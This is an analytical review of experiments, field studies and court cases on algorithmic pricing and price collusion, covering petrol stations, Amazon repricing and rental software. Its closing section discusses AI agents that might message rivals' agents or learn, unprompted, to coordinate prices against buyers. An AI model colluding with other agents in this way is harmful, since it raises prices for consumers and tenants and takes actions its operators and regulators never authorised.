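Zhou and colleagues report a deadweight loss of 363, measured from an output of 9 units, the most that the two sellers could make together. The loss is 344 if measured from the competitive output of 6 units, and 368 if measured from the 12 units at which the price would equal the cost. The choice of baseline matters little here only because the loss is so large.

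The price depends heavily on the demand curve. Under this formula, a higher price never reduces the sellers' revenue, so a cartel would raise the price without limit if the minimum output of 0.1 did not cap it at 600. Few real products are like this, because buyers find substitutes. If a substitute were available at 60, the sellers could not charge more than 60, and the buyers could lose at most 120 × ln(3), or about 132. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a program can teach a person to restrict output, but it provides little evidence of how high a price would go.

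Zhou and colleagues call the collusion inevitable for a rational rival, but they also note that three-round patterns can beat steady restraint, even at k = 1. A student who cycled through 0.4, 1.5 and 0.1 units against the rule they used would earn about 99, 87 and 16, an average of 67.6 instead of 65.2. This would also help the buyers, whose loss would average about 193 a round instead of about 400.

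Two features of the experiment probably made the rule more effective than it would be elsewhere. The rule requires knowing how much the rival earns, and a firm rarely knows a competitor's costs. The students also knew that the program would never change, so they had little reason to punish it for taking the larger share. A manager facing a rival firm might refuse the unequal split in the hope of a better one.

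Nobody in that laboratory lost money when the price rose, because a formula simulated the buyers. This is normal in experiments on collusion. Johnsen and Kvaløy (2018), in *Conspiracy Against the Public*, knew of no earlier one in which third parties lost money from the participants' collusion. Other experiments test whether people hold back when the outsider is real and the participants know it.

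### Identical dilemmas, different bystanders

van der Iest, Dijkstra and Stokman (2011), in *Not ‘Just the two of us’*, gave 176 students in South Carolina a prisoner's dilemma to play once for money. Mutual cooperation paid each player 3 dollars and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 5 and a lone cooperator nothing. The researchers varied only the payoff of a third student, who could not influence the result and whom they really paid.

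| Third student | Paid if both cooperate | Paid if one does | Paid if neither does | Share of players who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 30.2% (13 of 43) |
| Indifferent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 38.6% (17 of 44) |
| Gains when the players defect | 0 | 2 | 5 | 18.2% (8 of 44) |
| Gains when the players cooperate | 5 | 2 | 0 | 28.9% (13 of 45) |

Van der Iest and colleagues describe the third row as the price cartel and the fourth as the fishing quota. None of the versions with a third student differed significantly from the plain dilemma. The only significant difference was that people cooperated less when a bystander stood to gain from defection (third row) than when the bystander was indifferent (second row).

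In the cartel version, a player who cooperated instead of defecting raised the other two people's combined earnings by 1 dollar, whatever the other player did. In the quota version, the same choice raised them by 6 dollars. In both versions, cooperating cost the player 2 dollars if the other player cooperated and 1 dollar if not. Yet cooperation rose only from 18 per cent in the cartel version to 29 per cent in the quota version, a difference that could be chance.

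The groups were too small for the comparison with the plain dilemma to rule out a substantial effect. The drop from 30 to 18 per cent amounts to five people, and by a rough calculation the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 30 percentage points to a rise of 6.

In a second study, van der Iest and colleagues asked 124 students in Groningen to play all four versions for imaginary points. They analysed the 73 who had understood the rules perfectly. Cooperation was again lowest in the cartel version, at 27 per cent, against 33 to 36 per cent in the others. The differences were again not significant.

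They had also measured each student's social value orientation, meaning how the student likes to divide points with a stranger. In one of nine choices, the student could take 480 and give 480, take 540 and give 280, or take 480 and give 80. The first choice is prosocial, the second maximises one's own points, and the third maximises the lead over the other person.

The averages had concealed differences between students. Compared with the plain dilemma, students who made more prosocial choices cooperated more when a bystander would benefit from cooperation, and students who made more competitive choices defected more when a bystander would benefit from defection. The second result rests on few people, because the average student made only 0.7 competitive choices out of nine. It is also odd that competitive students, who dislike being behind, were the ones who acted in the bystander's interest.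 One explanation from van der Iest and colleagues is that a bystander who gains from defection gives people an excuse to do what pays them best.

Any member of a cartel has such an excuse. Undercutting the others is profitable and also helps the public, so both selfish and conscientious sellers have a reason to cheat. If members care about outsiders at all, cartels should therefore be less stable than other kinds of cooperation.

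### Guilt towards the outsider

Engel and Zhurakhovska (2014), in *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities*, found a clearer reduction in conditional cooperation, which is the willingness to cooperate provided that the other player does. Most accounts of why people manage shared resources better than theory predicts rely on it. Active players' conditional cooperation fell significantly when cooperation harmed an inactive participant.

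This could be because the players dislike unequal payoffs, want to repay kindness, or prefer the largest total payoff for everyone. Engel and Zhurakhovska report that their design rules out all three motives and that only guilt aversion, a reluctance to let other people down, fits the results. They also report that guilt was strongest when the players raised their own payoffs at the outsider's expense, as a successful cartel does.

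This explanation was reached by ruling out alternatives, so it could be wrong if one was missed, but later work by other researchers supports it. Haucap, Heldman and Rau (2023), in *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities*, used a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation could harm a passive third person. The harm mainly changed the behavior of guilt-averse women, who cooperated less often whether or not they knew anything about the other player. Without the harm, women and men cooperated equally. As in Groningen, the response came mainly from some of the participants.

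However, a drop in cooperation does not always reflect concern for outsiders. Delaney and Jacobson, whose own experiment follows, describe one by Engel and Rockenbach (2011) in which groups paid into a common project that harmed some bystanders, benefited others and did not affect the rest. In all three cases, groups contributed less when bystanders were present, unless group members could not end up poorer than the bystanders. People who contribute less because bystanders might overtake them are protecting their own position, but a researcher who tested only the harmful project could have mistaken this for concern for the bystanders.

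### Outsiders in the same room or another one

In *Those Outsiders*, Delaney and Jacobson (2013) studied projects that help a small group but do greater harm to people outside it, such as a dam that damages farms downstream. They recruited 236 students at Georgia State University and put them in groups of four for eight rounds. Each member had 20 tokens per round. A token kept was worth 2 cents to its owner, and a token paid into the group's fund was worth 1 cent to each of the four members. Paying in a token cost the contributor 1 cent and gave the other three members 1 cent each.

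In some rounds there were two outsiders, each of whom lost 3 cents for every token in the fund. Each token contributed then brought the group a net gain of 2 cents and cost the outsiders 6 cents in total. Someone who cared about everybody equally would have kept every token, and so would someone who cared only about their own money. Only people who valued their own group above the outsiders, or who felt bound to match what the others paid, had reason to contribute.

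The researchers chose the outsiders in two ways. Local outsiders were drawn at random from other groups in the same session, and participants learned only at the end whether they had been chosen. Remote outsiders sat in a different room, answered a short survey for a fixed fee, and lost part of the fee when the group contributed.

| | Share of tokens paid in | Group's net gain over eight rounds | Outsiders' loss over eight rounds |
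|---|---|---|---|
| No outsiders | 47.3% | $6.05 | – |
| Local outsiders | 24.9% | $3.19 | $9.57 |
| Remote outsiders | 43.4% | $5.55 | $16.66 |

The last two columns follow from the average contributions and the payoffs. Contributions fell by almost half when the outsiders were in the same room, and by a statistically insignificant 8 per cent when they were in another room. In the second case, each of the two outsiders lost more than 8 dollars, while each of the four group members gained about 1.40 dollars.

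Delaney and Jacobson attribute the difference to contact, but the two kinds of outsider also differed in other ways. Any member of a group with local outsiders might turn out to be an outsider to another group, which may have led people to put themselves in the outsider's place or to see the other groups as rivals. Every participant played once with outsiders and once without. When only the first half is counted, the gap between local and remote outsiders is no longer significant, although the drop caused by local outsiders remains.

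In another version, one member at a time earned 3 cents instead of 1 from each token in the fund. The position rotated, and everyone could see who held it and what everyone had contributed. The member who held it contributed almost everything, since that was profitable. The others could now do that member a favour by contributing too, and have it returned when their own turn came. They did so whether or not there were outsiders, and gave more to members who had been generous to them.

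In this version, the presence of local outsiders had no significant effect on the other members' contributions. This may be partly because the fund was less wasteful, with each token costing society 2 cents overall instead of 4. But the pattern also fits the idea that personal favours within a group reduce concern for people outside it, who in this experiment could neither earn nor return favours.

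### Partners who cooperate more when it hurts the public

In Johnsen and Kvaløy's experiment, the harm appeared to strengthen cooperation. They had 120 students at the University of Stavanger in Norway play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Mutual cooperation paid each player 40 units and mutual defection 25. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator 12. After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another with the same partner, so each pairing lasted four rounds on average. The players then changed partners and started again, at least 31 times in an hour. By the earlier calculation, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least 40 per cent, so cooperation was a possible equilibrium.

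Half the students played this game. The other half played the same game, except that whenever someone defected, the researchers paid 25 units to the university's student organisation, which looks after student welfare and includes every student as a member. The payment did not change the defector's own payoff. When a pair moved from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, the pair gained 30 units and the organisation received 50 fewer.

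| Share of choices that were cooperative | Plain game | Defection funds the student organisation |
|---|---|---|
| First round with the first partner | 55% | 35% |
| All rounds with the first partner | 44% | 23% |
| First rounds with all partners | 49% | 57% |
| All rounds with all partners | 37% | 48% |

Students whose cooperation cost the organisation money at first cooperated less than students in the plain game, as altruism would predict. From about the tenth partner on, they cooperated more, and their runs of unbroken cooperation lasted longer. Johnsen and Kvaløy estimate the gap at 21 percentage points over the last 11 partners, after adjusting for personal characteristics and other differences.

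They explain the reversal with a theory by Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt (2017), in which people care more about a partner who treats them better than they expected. A player in the version with the student organisation expects the partner to defect, if only for the sake of a good cause. When the partner cooperates instead, the pleasant surprise creates a bond. In the plain game, cooperation is less surprising and creates a weaker bond.

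How strong would the bond have to be? Suppose a player gives a weight of a to the partner's money and b to the student organisation's, where a weight of 1 would mean valuing it like one's own. Against a partner who cooperates, cooperating is worth 40 + 40a in that round and defecting is worth 50 + 12a + 25b. Cooperating is better, even without any future rounds, if

28a ≥ 10 + 25b

A player who doesn't care about the organisation needs the bond, a, to be at least 0.36 to cooperate, while one who values the organisation at 0.2 needs it to be at least 0.54. Players who care about the organisation therefore need a stronger bond to cooperate. The theory allows the bond to grow by enough but does not require it. Malmendier and Schmidt found support for the theory in an experiment where a gift had a stronger effect on the receiver if returning the favour hurt a third party.

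The evidence is better for the early fall in cooperation than for the later rise. The first choices came from 120 people who had not yet played anyone, and 33 of 60 cooperated in one version against 21 of 60 in the other. After that, the 20 students in each session kept meeting each other, so one session could settle into cooperation and another into defection for reasons unrelated to the student organisation. Johnsen and Kvaløy ran only three sessions of each version. Their statistical tests allow for repeated choices by the same student but not for students in a session influencing one another, which probably makes the later difference look more certain than it is. Even with these tests, the overall difference of 37 against 48 per cent is significant only at the 10 per cent level without the adjustments.

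The published version, by Johnsen and Kvaløy (2021), makes weaker claims than the working paper. Its abstract reports that the harm "tends to" increase collusion and that experienced players cooperate at least as much as those in the plain game. In both versions, any concern the students had for the organisation did not last.

### Why the results differ

The tasks differed across these experiments. The next table shows how one cooperative choice affected each party in the versions where cooperation did harm. Where there are two figures, the first applies if the partner cooperates and the second if the partner defects.

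| Experiment | Cost to the player | Gain to partner or group | Loss to outsiders | Cooperation without harm, then with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Iest and colleagues | $2 or $1 | $3 or $4 | $2 or $3 | 30%, 18% |
| Johnsen and Kvaløy, first partner | 10 or 13 units | 28 or 25 units | 25 units | 44%, 23% |
| Johnsen and Kvaløy, all partners | 10 or 13 units | 28 or 25 units | 25 units | 37%, 48% |
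| Delaney and Jacobson, same room | 1 cent | 3 cents | 6 cents | 47%, 25% |
| Delaney and Jacobson, other room | 1 cent | 3 cents | 6 cents | 47%, 43% |

In Johnsen and Kvaløy's game, cooperating gives the partner 28 or 25 and takes 25 from the student organisation, so someone who valued both equally would see almost no benefit in it. In Delaney and Jacobson's game, the outsiders lose twice what the rest of the group gains. If people were adding up gains and losses, harm to outsiders should have reduced cooperation most in that game, and the distance between rooms should have made no difference.

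Repetition explains part of the disagreement. Where people decided once, or had only just started, they cooperated less when it harmed an outsider, although van der Iest and colleagues' groups were too small to confirm this. The only clear rise in cooperation came in a two-player game where each player could reward or punish the other directly, after many rounds with many partners. Players in Delaney and Jacobson's rotating game, who could also direct favours at each other, likewise showed little concern for outsiders. Their game with equal returns was also repeated, but members could not reward one colleague without rewarding all of them, and they showed more consideration for the outsiders in the same room.

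This would also reconcile Johnsen and Kvaløy's results with those of Bland and Nikiforakis (2015), who studied one-shot games in which two players had to coordinate but had no time to form a bond. According to Johnsen and Kvaløy, those players gave up money to avoid doing large harm to a third person, but ignored the harm when they had strong incentives to choose the harmful option.

Who the outsider is may matter as much. The third person in South Carolina was a student who had just finished another experiment, and Engel and Zhurakhovska's outsider was also an individual participant. The student organisation is an institution with thousands of members, and each defection gave it about a third of a euro. Consumers facing a cartel are more like the student organisation, since each loses a little and nobody in the cartel meets them. An older experiment by Schwartz-Shea and Simmons, summarised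 by Delaney and Jacobson, is consistent with the idea that the outsider's identity matters. Cooperation between players reduced donations to a charity, and players cooperated more when they thought the charity less deserving. They also cooperated more when they could talk to each other.

The kind of harm also differed. Delaney and Jacobson's outsiders lost money that was already theirs, whereas the student organisation only missed a donation. People often regard taking as worse than not giving, so the students in Stavanger may not have thought of cooperation as harming anyone. That would explain why the organisation stopped influencing them, but not why they cooperated more than in the plain game.

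The experiments changed several things at once, so no single difference explains all the results. Johnsen and Kvaløy combined repetition with an institutional victim and a missed donation. Delaney and Jacobson varied both the distance to the outsiders and whether participants might be outsiders themselves. Neither study tested whether a long partnership would override concern for an identified person who loses money. A more direct test would repeat the Stavanger game with another student in place of the organisation, and with enough separate sessions to distinguish a real rise in cooperation from chance differences between sessions.

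It is also unclear why van der Iest and colleagues' players cooperated no more when a bystander would benefit than when there was no bystander. They may have feared falling behind, the explanation Engel and Rockenbach proposed. In the quota version, a player who cooperated with a defector got nothing, while the bystander got 2 dollars and the defector 5. In *Social Dilemmas as Exchange Dilemmas*, Dijkstra and van Assen (2016) studied exchanges that affect third parties and found defection to be "omnipresent" in two very different experiments. They concluded that cooperation in many real dilemmas may be harder to achieve than prisoner's dilemmas suggest.

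None of these experiments combined a shaping program with a real victim. Zhou and colleagues' students faced a program that made restraint profitable, but the students harmed no one. In the other experiments, students' cooperation did harm a third party, but their partners were people with no plan to train them. A person who cooperates with a program has no human partner to feel loyal to, which removes the bond that Johnsen and Kvaløy rely on. The person can also blame the program for the harm, which might weaken the guilt that Engel and Zhurakhovska found. The first effect would make harmful cooperation less likely, and the second would make it more likely.

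## Evidence from real markets and court cases

Petrol stations, online merchants and landlords use software to set prices, and the customers and tenants who pay those prices are the third parties. Researchers who study these markets usually have to infer who used the software and estimate what prices would have been without it.

### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government unit in real time since 2013. Clark and Ershov, working with Stephanie Assad and Lei Xu, used these records to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in the number of price changes each station made per day, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if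 at least two of these measures changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

A simple comparison of adopters with other stations could mislead, because an ambitious manager might both buy the software and raise margins. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a head office's decision to support the software should have little to do with conditions at one station. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average.

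The effect depended on competition. In a 2021 version of the study, stations with no competitor in their postcode had no significant change in average margin, and their highest prices fell slightly. Markets with two stations had the following results, compared with markets where neither station adopted:

| Stations that adopted | Change in margin | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two | None | None |
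| Both | +3.2 cents a litre (38%) | +4 cents a litre |

An increase of 4 cents a litre adds 2 euros to the price of filling a 50-litre tank. In Clark and Ershov's 2020 version, the estimated rise in margins was 28 per cent, so the estimate is sensitive to the method. The paper published in 2024 reports the same pattern in markets with two or three stations, where margins rose only if every station adopted pricing algorithms.

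Better demand forecasts do not easily explain this pattern, because they would also help a station with no rival or one whose rival had no software. The software seems to have changed how the stations competed. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted it, which fits programs that slowly learn from each other's reactions. Stations in these markets also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Two programs that respond to cuts this way learn not to undercut each other, as Calvano and colleagues' programs did.

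This evidence has weaknesses. The researchers identified adopters partly by how fast they responded, so faster reactions are partly built into the result, although the difference between price cuts and price rises is not. The 2021 version used data up to December 2018, so it covers only about six months of higher margins for stations that adopted in mid-2017.

The researchers also did not know which program each station used. If both stations in a market had bought the same program, its supplier could have coordinated their prices without either program learning anything about the other. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities find out which stations use which software. They know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software firms or the petrol brands.

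### Merchants who raise prices to be followed

On Amazon, several merchants often sell the same product on one page, and most sales go to a single featured offer, usually the cheapest. Many merchants hire a repricing company, whose program changes their prices automatically. The simplest rule undercuts the cheapest rival by a small amount, down to a minimum price. A resetting rule also undercuts, but when the price reaches the minimum, the rule raises it to a maximum. A rival's undercutting program then raises its own price to just below that maximum, and both prices start falling again.

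Leon Musolff studied these rules in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, using data from a repricing company. Merchants who started using the software cut their prices by 17 per cent, and market prices fell by 10 per cent. But when a merchant facing fewer than six serious competitors adopted resetting, the competitors' prices and the market price both eventually rose by 11.4 per cent.

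Skipped resets helped to show that resets cause rivals to raise their prices. The company's system skipped some scheduled resets when it was overloaded, mostly because of activity on unrelated products. Competitors' prices were about 1.2 per cent higher on days when the reset went ahead than on days when it was skipped, and the featured price was about 1.9 per cent higher.

Resetting is the closest thing to shaping in these field studies, because a merchant gives up sales for a while to move a rival's price. One repricing company advertised resets at night, when few people shop, as a way to drive up prices across all competitors. However, the rival's program does not learn. It follows the price because of a fixed rule, which the resetting merchant exploits. Only the rival's owner could learn, by changing the rule.

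In Musolff's model, the average price over a cycle is the monopoly price. Suppose two merchants have no costs and the number of units buyers want is 20 minus the price. If both merchants only undercut each other, the price falls to zero, but if one resets its price, the price falls from 16 to 4 and then jumps back to 16. The middle column below assumes that every price in that range lasts equally long.

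| | Both undercut | One resets | Steady monopoly price of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchants' profit | 0 | 88 | 100 |
| Buyers' surplus | 200 | 56 | 50 |
| Total surplus | 200 | 144 | 150 |

Compared with undercutting, the merchants gain 88 and the buyers lose 144. Like the sellers who held up the price in Lee's experiment, the merchant that resets earns less than the one that undercuts, because it makes no sales while waiting for its rival to follow.

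How much buyers lose from resetting depends on the baseline. If a product's price fell by 9.67 per cent when merchants began to use the software, then rose by 11.4 per cent when one of them started resetting, it would end up less than 1 per cent above its original level. Resetting could therefore cost buyers a good deal compared with simple undercutting, but almost nothing compared with having no software. This is only an illustration, because the two estimates come from different sets of products. Musolff also found that price cycles were still relatively rare, even among products with at least one merchant using a repricing tool.

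### Rents recommended by shared software

RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends a rent for each flat. Landlords reportedly accept its recommendations 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, collected records from industry surveys, press releases and social media showing which property managers used such software and when. They matched these to rents and occupancy in large apartment buildings in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the buildings used pricing software.

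Pricing software could affect rents by helping landlords respond to the market or by coordinating them. Either would produce higher rents and more empty flats in a boom, but in a recession responsive landlords should cut rents faster than others, while coordinated landlords should keep them up. Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords who used the software charged lower rents than non-users during the recession of 2008–2010 and had fewer empty flats. In the recovery of 2014–2016, they charged more and had more empty flats. The software therefore did help landlords respond to the market, and some tenants benefited.

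There were also signs of coordination. Users charged more and had more empty flats in neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same program. The number of buildings using a competing program made no significant difference.

To test for coordination more formally, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how tenants in ten cities respond to rents. If a typical building raises its rent by 1 per cent, it loses about 3.3 per cent of its tenants. If all the buildings in the data do so together, they lose only about 1.3 per cent, because fewer tenants have somewhere else to go. Landlords who maximise their joint profit will therefore charge more than landlords who each maximise their own.

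Nobody outside the firms knows the landlords' costs, so the researchers calculated what those costs would have to be under each assumption. They then checked which implied costs were less related to things that should not affect costs, such as how many similar buildings compete nearby. Before RealPage bought its competitor in December 2017, joint profit maximisation fitted better for users of each of the two main programs, with test statistics of 2.67 and 2.93 (anything above 1.96 is significant). There was no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs.

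By this estimate, coordination raised the average rent of an affected flat by $24.90 a month in 2019. About 4.2 million flats used the software, so the total was about $105 million a month. The paper gives an annual total of $1.5 billion, but twelve months at that rate come to about $1.26 billion. Calder-Wang and Kim regard the figure as a lower bound because it leaves out landlords without the software, who could also raise their rents when competitors did. It also covers only the effect of coordination, and does not subtract what tenants gained when the software cut rents faster in a recession.

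The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) put the cost of coordination much higher, at about 70 dollars a month for each affected flat. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024), that calculation used estimates of how tenants respond to rent increases from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. In that version, a building that raised its rent by 1 per cent on its own lost 4.8 per cent of its tenants, but if all buildings did so together, they lost 1.9 per cent. Both numbers have since changed by about a third, so the White House estimate is out of date.

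In an article published by PYMNTS, a trade news site, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol question how much landlords could gain by coordinating. They argue that nearly full buildings have little room for tenants who leave a more expensive competitor, so raising rents together gains landlords little more than raising them separately. This could explain why Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is small. They also note that a landlord may leave a flat empty to wait for a better tenant, so empty flats do not prove coordination.

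### Prices can rise without shaping

Calder-Wang and Kim did not have access to the software and say they cannot explain how the coordination arose. The programs might have learned to coordinate, or someone might have written joint profit maximisation into the code. A simple error in estimating demand could also be responsible. If a program uses data in which many buildings raised their rents together, it will underestimate how many tenants would leave if one building raised its rent alone, and recommend too high a rent to each landlord. In that case, no landlord or program would be influencing what another learned.

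Pooling data could also change rents without any coordination, because a landlord who knows more about demand may charge more while competing as hard as before. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, proposes a method for distinguishing rents that better information could explain from rents that would require a threat of punishment.

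The supplier's incentives are also unclear. Harrington has argued that the supplier should recommend competitive prices, because high prices could deter new customers. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that coordinated prices, which rise as more landlords join, might help the supplier keep existing customers.

These objections apply less to the German petrol stations. Their margins rose a year after adoption, which looks more like learning than a fixed rule that would have raised them immediately. But station owners might also have needed a year to trust the software or adjust its settings. To show shaping, researchers would need records of how each program changed in response to the other, and none of these studies had them.

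### Advertisers who bid through one agency

Buyers can also gain at a seller's expense. Francesco Decarolis and Gabriele Rovigatti studied advertisers who bid for search ads through specialised agencies. According to Clark and Ershov's 2021 summary, an agency that bids for many advertisers lowers the prices they pay at the expense of the platform that sells the ads.

Suppose one agency represents two advertisers who value an ad space at 1 and 0.6, and an independent advertiser values it at 0.3. In a second-price auction where everyone bids their true value, the first advertiser pays 0.6. If the agency withdraws the second advertiser's bid, the first pays 0.3. The agency's clients together gain 0.3 at the platform's expense, and the same advertiser still gets the space. In the model described earlier, one bidder has to pay the other to stay out. Here, the agency controls both bids, so neither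 advertiser has to learn to cooperate.

Decarolis and Rovigatti used data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions to estimate that the average increase in concentration from mergers between advertising agencies reduced the platform's revenue by about 11 per cent. They measured the effect of having fewer agencies and did not test whether the agencies' programs learned to coordinate.

Coordination between pricing programs can also benefit shoppers by making advertising cheaper. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) studies learning programs that choose both a price and an advertising bid, and uses data from Amazon. When shoppers find it hard to search, the programs can settle on prices below the competitive level because they learn to bid less for advertising, which lowers sellers' costs. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing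 Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* reports that the effect reverses when shoppers compare more, as they do for electronics. Coordination that helps people buying toothpaste could therefore harm people buying headphones.

### Why American law looks for an agreement

The main American law against price fixing, section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Dorner (2021) explains in *Algorithmic collusion* that courts read this as a ban on agreements to limit competition, and usually want evidence that the firms communicated. Harm to buyers alone does not violate the section. Richard Posner, a former appeals judge, wrote that the act forbids sellers to agree not to compete but does not require them to compete.

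Courts allow firms to keep prices high without an agreement partly for practical reasons. In a 1988 case, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, accepted that it is undesirable for firms to set high prices in the expectation that rivals will do the same. But he thought a remedy was almost impossible to design, because no court can sensibly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react.

That argument is weaker for software, because a regulator can inspect a program's code or test its behaviour, while a judge cannot inspect a manager's habits of thought. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could prohibit particular pricing rules, or run a program in simulated markets before a firm uses it. A program that punished every price cut would fail such a test.

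If courts find an agreement, they treat ordinary price fixing between competitors as illegal in itself, so nobody has to prove that it did harm. They judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against any benefits.

### The rental cases and new state laws

Tenants began suing RealPage and its customers in 2022. According to *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026), courts have disagreed over which standard applies to rental software. The court in the RealPage case accepted that the landlords had coordinated on pricing to some extent, but chose the rule of reason. It noted that the landlords had started using the software at different times, had not communicated directly, and still made some pricing decisions themselves. It also noted that nothing enforced the recommended rents and that algorithmic pricing was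 new. Under the rule of reason, the court has to weigh harm to tenants against benefits such as faster rent cuts in a recession, which makes estimates such as Calder-Wang and Kim's important.

The US Department of Justice brought its own case against RealPage in August 2024 and reached a settlement in November 2025. The proposed terms would bar the software from using competitors' private data when it recommends rents, bar RealPage from training its models on private data less than a year old, and provide for a court-appointed monitor. As of February 2026, cases brought by state attorneys general, and others against the software company Yardi, were still open.

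Some states have passed laws without waiting for the courts. In October 2025, New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that pools data from several owners and recommends prices. The same month, California passed a law covering all industries. It prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices.

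These measures apply mainly to shared programs and shared data. Two petrol stations whose separately bought programs learned to match each other's price cuts would share neither. A merchant that resets its price on Amazon may lead its rivals to raise theirs by more than 10 per cent without making any agreement with them.

### Europe and AI agents

Article 101 of the European Union's founding treaty prohibits agreements between competitors and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. EU law still allows each firm to adapt independently to what its rivals do. Clark and Ershov conclude that in most jurisdictions, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law, even if prices rise as a result.

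In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested two legal changes if evidence of harm emerged. In cases of illegal conduct, a firm would have to prove that its algorithm had not contributed, and software suppliers could also become liable. In 2019, a British expert panel said the legal approach might have to change if there were more evidence of algorithms coordinating on their own. That year, the French and German competition authorities doubted that experiments with learning programs were strong evidence about real markets.

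Officials were also cautious about whether programs could make agreements. Dorner quotes Margrethe Vestager, then European Commissioner for Competition, as saying that automated systems reaching a meeting of minds was "still science fiction", though authorities should be ready for it. These statements all came before the pricing experiments with language models. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm like an employee under the firm's control, so a firm cannot escape liability by blaming its software.

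That rule should also cover an AI agent that messages a competitor's agent and agrees on a price. It does not settle whether two agents that only watch each other's prices have made an agreement. The tests that Clark and Ershov propose could catch agents that punish price cuts, but they would miss the seller in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' proof, which gets its rival to charge more without reacting to the rival's price.
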